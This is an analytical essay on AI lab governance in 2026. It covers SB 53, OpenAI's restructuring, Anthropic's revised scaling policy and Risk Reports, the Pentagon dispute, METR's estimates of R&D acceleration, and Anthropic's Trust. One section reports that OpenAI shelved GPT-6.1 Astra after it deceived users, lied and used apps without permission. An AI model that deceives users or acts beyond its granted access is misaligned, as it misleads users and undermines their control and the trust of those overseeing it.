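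Before SB 53, a company that broke its own framework risked only its reputation. California can now fine it up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine alone would hardly deter a leading developer. The EU can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide revenue.

A company can still avoid breaking its framework by promising less. SB 53 lets it change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The two leading labs have also written separate documents for regulators, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. When OpenAI (2026) published its document in May, it said that its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Those practices are probably still voluntary.

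The law has nonetheless led OpenAI to bring back at least one subject it had removed. In April 2025 OpenAI removed the risk of AI manipulating people from its framework and said it would handle that risk through its terms of service. The EU code, published that July, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework in September, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on it. Anthropic's policy had not covered manipulation, so neither company can have copied this from Anthropic.

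Anthropic publicly supported California's SB 53, and Anthropic's safety framework gave legislators a working example. California would probably have passed some law without the company's help, since the legislature had already approved a stricter bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed. Legislators based SB 53 on documents that the leading companies already had, which made it easier to pass but limited how much it could change at those companies. The law probably makes more difference at developers that had weaker frameworks or none.

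A company that has already paid for a safeguard gains if the law makes its competitors pay for it too. In August 2026 OpenAI called for SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and testing. It had just begun to expand its own monitoring, at considerable cost. If other companies do the same, voluntary safeguards could lead to stricter laws even when rivals don't copy the safeguards.

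### Company form and published test results

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since 2021. When Altman announced in May 2025 that OpenAI's commercial arm would become one, he called this the standard form for such labs and named Anthropic and xAI as examples. But CNBC later reported that xAI had dropped its benefit corporation status a year before Altman's announcement.

OpenAI completed the change that October, apparently for mainly financial reasons. Its old structure capped what investors could earn, and the new one does not. One investor, SoftBank, had made part of a very large investment depend on a new structure. A nonprofit foundation still appoints the company's board, on terms that OpenAI negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Anthropic chose the form to protect its mission from investors, whereas OpenAI adopted it partly to let investors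 earn more. Anthropic's example may have made the change look respectable, but the change does not show that OpenAI became more cautious.

Companies also publish system cards, which describe how a model performed in safety tests. Researchers at Google proposed short "model cards" in 2018, and OpenAI released a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, before Anthropic had published its framework. Anthropic copied the practice, though it has since published some of the longest cards. In April 2025, OpenAI said it would continue to publish its findings with each frontier release, which left it free to choose which models were covered. That same month, it released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying the model was not at the frontier.

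### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back for instructions.

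Holding back a finished model, as Anthropic did with the first Claude, is the sort of conduct a race to the top should produce. But OpenAI also had strong reasons of its own to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, which lied and used apps without permission, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Businesses would quickly notice an AI agent that did this, and OpenAI would lose customers.

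Political pressure was also unusually high. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington. It also came about two months after the Hugging Face hack.

Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September, a day before Amodei published his essay, that Altman had used a staff meeting to raise the idea of a voluntary pause with rival labs. The article linked OpenAI's new caution to resignations, warnings from former researchers and the security incidents. Amodei's essay therefore cannot have started the discussion at OpenAI, though Anthropic's earlier conduct may have contributed to it.

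The decision may not have hurt OpenAI much. GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale only weeks before, and demand was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan to save computing power. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

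## How safety-focused labs changed under competition

OpenAI, the rival that Anthropic has most tried to influence, also began as a values-led entrant. Its founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 and argued that a lab with no duty to shareholders could put humanity's interests first. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any other careful project that came close to building AGI first.

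### OpenAI's change of form

Training large models soon cost more than donors would give. In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit created a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get anything beyond that. The nonprofit's board controlled the company.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. Altman was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety, so the episode did not test whether the board could stop a dangerous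 product. It showed that the board could not make the dismissal last against the staff and investors, even with full legal power to dismiss a chief executive.

OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement in 2024, according to The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers*. It also proposed a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit parent's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, and the business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it.

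The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the powers that OpenAI's nonprofit kept. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. The nonprofit lost its claim to all profits above the cap and now owns 26% of the company.

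*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by the critics' group Not For Private Gain, called the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original proposal. The nonprofit's powers may be hard to use. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee would have to overrule management to stop a release.

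OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* presents the company's new structure as a way to advance its mission and commercial success together. Each change in structure did make it easier to raise money for larger models. A lab that follows the frontier claim needs the same kind of money, so it takes on the same pressure that reshaped OpenAI.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The Star reports that Dario Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 partly because he thought it was putting commercialisation and speed ahead of safety. In 2023 Anthropic, which he co-founded, tried to commit itself to resisting the same pressure. Its Responsible Scaling Policy promised to pause development and release if its models were about to reach a new level of dangerous capability before the required safeguards were ready.

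This promise always had an exception, which Anthropic widened in October 2024 so that a competitor's weaker safeguards could justify lowering its own. Williams and Freund point out that the exception was in a footnote and that Anthropic did not correct the many people who thought the promise was binding.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
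|---|---|---|
| If new safeguards are not ready in time | Pause, unless the exception applies | No promise to pause |
| Safeguards already in place for biological and chemical weapons | Required, unless the exception applies | Required whatever rivals do |
| Security strong enough to stop theft by hostile states | Required for more capable models | Recommended to the whole industry |
| Models that greatly speed up AI research | Show that the risks are acceptable | Pursue goals in a public roadmap |
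| Report on the overall risk from its models | No regular report | Every three to six months |

The roadmap lists safety goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but not binding. According to Williams and Freund, the company also used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones, but now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. If rivals never act, both approaches can result in the same safeguards. They differ when nobody knows how well a rival protects its models, because Anthropic previously needed evidence to lower its safeguards and now needs evidence to raise them.

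Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy was that a company that pauses alone falls behind, leaves less careful developers in the lead, and loses the ability to do safety research. It also said that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. It also blamed politics, writing that "the policy environment has shifted toward prioritising AI competitiveness".

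Critics replied that the promise had been useful because releasing a model without the promised safeguards would have caused a scandal, and an actual pause would have shown governments that the danger was serious. Fewer people would probably be alarmed if the company called the risk unacceptable in a report but went ahead anyway. Critics also said that Anthropic had let people think the promise was firmer than it was, which made its new promises harder to believe.

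Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but later viewed it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they thought Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as a minimum level of safety staffing. They also argued that a company that blames the lack of regulation should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei's November proposal for federal legislation partly addresses this criticism.

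Anthropic's argument against promising to pause is strongest for long pauses, but in Version 3.0 it does not promise short ones either. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and was still at the frontier afterwards, so a lab could promise short pauses at much less risk to its position.

### The first Risk Reports

Anthropic offered its Risk Reports partly to make up for the lost promise, so their candor matters. In May 2026, METR reviewed what the February report said about AI speeding up AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how its models were used, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse.

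The August report came closer to a threshold in version 3.0, which imposes extra duties once a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2x and it considered a speed-up of more than 2x plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97x from one indicator in that version.

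METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

The public had therefore read a more reassuring account than the company's own staff had. But outsiders know this only because Anthropic showed METR the private version and let METR publish its criticism. Under the old policy, the company had no duty to publish such a report.

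### The dispute with the Pentagon

On the day Anthropic published version 3.0, it was also refusing to give up a different limit, its ban on the US military using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon would not accept restrictions from a supplier. The Star reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei that Tuesday and gave the company until Friday. Officials threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to take the software anyway.

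Anthropic did not give way, and Hegseth sanctioned it under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. On 27 August, a federal court in California ruled that the Pentagon's designation under one of the laws was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. But *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law 2–1 in September. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

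Rival labs took the work. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted any lawful use, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. Altman said that OpenAI's agreement also ruled out mass surveillance at home and kept people responsible for the use of force. OpenAI tightened the wording a few days later after criticism. The Pentagon had just rejected Anthropic's limits, which suggests that OpenAI's terms gave the Pentagon more room, though OpenAI may still have been imitating those limits.

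Rivals were also moving into weapons work before the deadline. The Star describes a Pentagon contest to build drone swarms that obey spoken orders. SpaceX and xAI entered it, although Musk had once argued against "new tools for killing people". OpenAI supported another company's entry but limited its own part to turning commanders' words into digital instructions.

So Anthropic's refusal did little to keep AI from the military, as one would expect from the replacement excuse. It may have done more to define what counts as unacceptable, because the dispute made people argue publicly about two specific uses of AI, and OpenAI felt it had to say it excluded them.

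The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, little more than a day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The designation was a much larger threat, because other companies that sell to the military might have had to drop Claude too. Anthropic also benefited when its app went to the top of Apple's American download chart that weekend. But it could not have known in February how the courts or its customers would react, and it took a serious risk to keep the limit.

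Competition probably puts the most pressure on promises that slow a lab down. The company that dropped its promise to pause did not give in to the Pentagon, so it was not simply abandoning its commitments whenever it came under pressure. One difference is that turning away a customer costs money but does not stop the company from improving its models, whereas a pause lets rivals overtake it.

### Whether safety-focused labs speed up the race

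Anthropic's models have been improving faster since the company entered the top group. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures.

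| Measure | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The earlier period in the overall judgement runs from March 2024 to October 2025. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help with research. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change and saw no obvious bottleneck ahead. The evidence comes largely from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

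In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) extrapolates the trend to full recursive self-improvement in less than a year, though he calls this naive. If the extrapolation is even roughly right, a lab that speeds up development now leaves everyone less time to make the next systems safe.

METR measured how fast Anthropic moves but not how much it speeds up its rivals, which it could do by revealing methods they copy or by making them spend more for fear of falling behind. Anthropic seems to take the risk of revealing methods seriously. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, in its words as quoted by METR, the material "could accelerate other AI developers". Removing it also makes the assessment harder for outsiders to check. A lab has to compromise between being open about risk and not helping its rivals, and the material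 it withholds is also commercially valuable.

The fear of falling behind depends on how close the leaders are. Karpf wrote in September that Anthropic was beating OpenAI "at its own game". In October, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI during the third quarter. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a close race is the dangerous case, because a leader with a narrow lead has little room to slow down for safety.

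Critics also blame Anthropic's founders for work they did before the company existed. According to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, Dario Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 advanced chips in a supercomputer that Microsoft was about to deliver to OpenAI. At the time, leading university labs considered ten chips a luxury. Some colleagues argued for a more gradual approach, but Amodei thought OpenAI should build the largest model it could, delay its release, and use the lead to make it safe.

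OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta then pressed for large models of their own. Executives at those companies mostly held back until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so OpenAI led for more than two years. It spent part of that time turning its models into products. This is a discouraging precedent for the argument that a safety-focused lab should lead so that it has time to be careful.

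Some of the founders' safety research may also have sped up the commercial development of AI. In 2017, Amodei and colleagues published a method of training AI on people's judgements of which of two results was better. They saw it as a step toward systems that do what people want, but it also helped turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for.

In Anthropic's defence, other companies already had the money and knowledge to build similar models when it became a serious competitor, so its effect on the pace of AI development since then may be modest. It also held back its first Claude model in 2022, when a release might have started the AI boom early. Amodei concedes that leading "also accelerates the field" and that the company has made many mistakes, but he thinks its record supports the strategy. A leading company can also warn others from experience. In September, Amodei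 asked the industry to slow down, and the first reason he gave was the acceleration he had seen since the summer.

Nobody has measured how much faster OpenAI and Google move because of Anthropic. A researcher could test whether they are more likely to bring forward releases and order extra computing power after Anthropic launches a surprisingly strong model than after a disappointing one. On present evidence, the charge of speeding up competitors is better supported for the Anthropic founders' years at OpenAI, when few others were willing to spend so much on language models, than for Anthropic in 2026.

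### The Trust and the stock listing

Anthropic's founders structured the company to protect against drift. The protections include its duties as a public benefit corporation and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is designed to have five trustees and elects and removes four of the seven directors. The November 2026 stock listing left the Trust with four seats but changed who fills the others. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an online post, describes the earlier arrangement, and Anthropic's prospectus describes the new one.

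| Who elects directors | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| The Trust | 4 | 4 |
| Holders of common shares | 2 | See the last row |
| Outside investors with preferred shares | 1 | None |
| All shareholders, with 50.1% of the votes held by the founders | None | 3 |

Outside investors therefore lost a board seat when the company went public, which makes a shareholder revolt like the one at Etsy even less likely to succeed. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors will serve staggered three-year terms if most of the founders leave and their special share disappears. A hostile buyer would then need several years to replace the board.

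The listing also gave employees a vote that can be used against the Trust. The vote covers one designated seat among the Trust's four, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. If the Trust names a director to that seat, or removes one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the question to employees. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee. KSL says Nasdaq's usual rules for independent committees would not have allowed this. If employees sided with the founders, the Trust could count on only three seats, the same number the founders can fill.

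Employees might defend the mission against a careless trustee, but they also own shares. In 2023, OpenAI's staff backed the chief executive against the board while waiting for a chance to sell some of their shares.

The Trust depends heavily on who serves on it. Its four members in late October had made their careers in global health, central banking, national security and physics. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing them was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the founders had helped select the first trustees. The agreement that governs the Trust is not public, so outsiders cannot check how it could be changed or dissolved.

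It is also unclear who could stop a particular model. Frazier found no explicit rule in the prospectus that such decisions must go to the board. Under Version 3.0, the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report in one case, when Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because rivals' models already pose a similar danger. OpenAI has moved further from its original form, but its nonprofit committee has a clearer and broader written power to halt a release, which two attorneys general obtained as a condition of the restructuring.

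The market can still put pressure on a company whose shareholders have few votes. Anthropic will probably need to raise more money for computing, and a low share price would make that more expensive and reduce the value of its staff's shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the company less because of its public purpose. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put growing pressure on the whole structure. By early December the shares had traded for only about two weeks, which was too short to see any effect. The founders of Compartamos also said that profit served the mission, but critics judged them by what borrowers paid.

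### Telling drift from honest revision

A company may rewrite its policies because it has learned something or because it has lost the courage to keep them. It can give sensible reasons in either case, so its later actions are more informative than the reasons it gives.

Loosening a rule just before it takes effect is some evidence of drift. In May 2025, about a week before it first released a model under stronger security rules, Anthropic narrowed those rules so that they no longer had to stop the most sophisticated insiders. Version 3.0 of its safety policy dropped the duty to protect future models from hostile states before any model had triggered it. But a company often learns how hard a rule is to follow only when it tries to comply, so it could also revise a rule in good faith at that point.

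A better test of whether Anthropic has drifted would come if a law or an enforceable agreement bound every leading developer. Anthropic said that it could not promise to pause because rivals and governments would not do the same, and that reason would then no longer apply. A company that had given its real reason would restore the promise, while one that had drifted would probably find another reason not to. Anthropic's lobbying can be judged earlier, by whether it still supports strict rules once legislators have written the details and worked out how the rules would burden the leading developer.

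Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He did not say what evidence would convince him, so nobody outside the company could tell whether it had kept its word. A written test, judged by METR or another outside body, would let outsiders see if Anthropic broke its promise.

The strongest evidence that the OpenAI nonprofit's committee has real power would be a decision to halt a model that management wanted to sell. If the committee halts nothing for many years, that could mean that management was careful or that the committee was weak. Outsiders likewise can't properly judge Anthropic's Trust until it has opposed the founders on a decision with a lot of money at stake.
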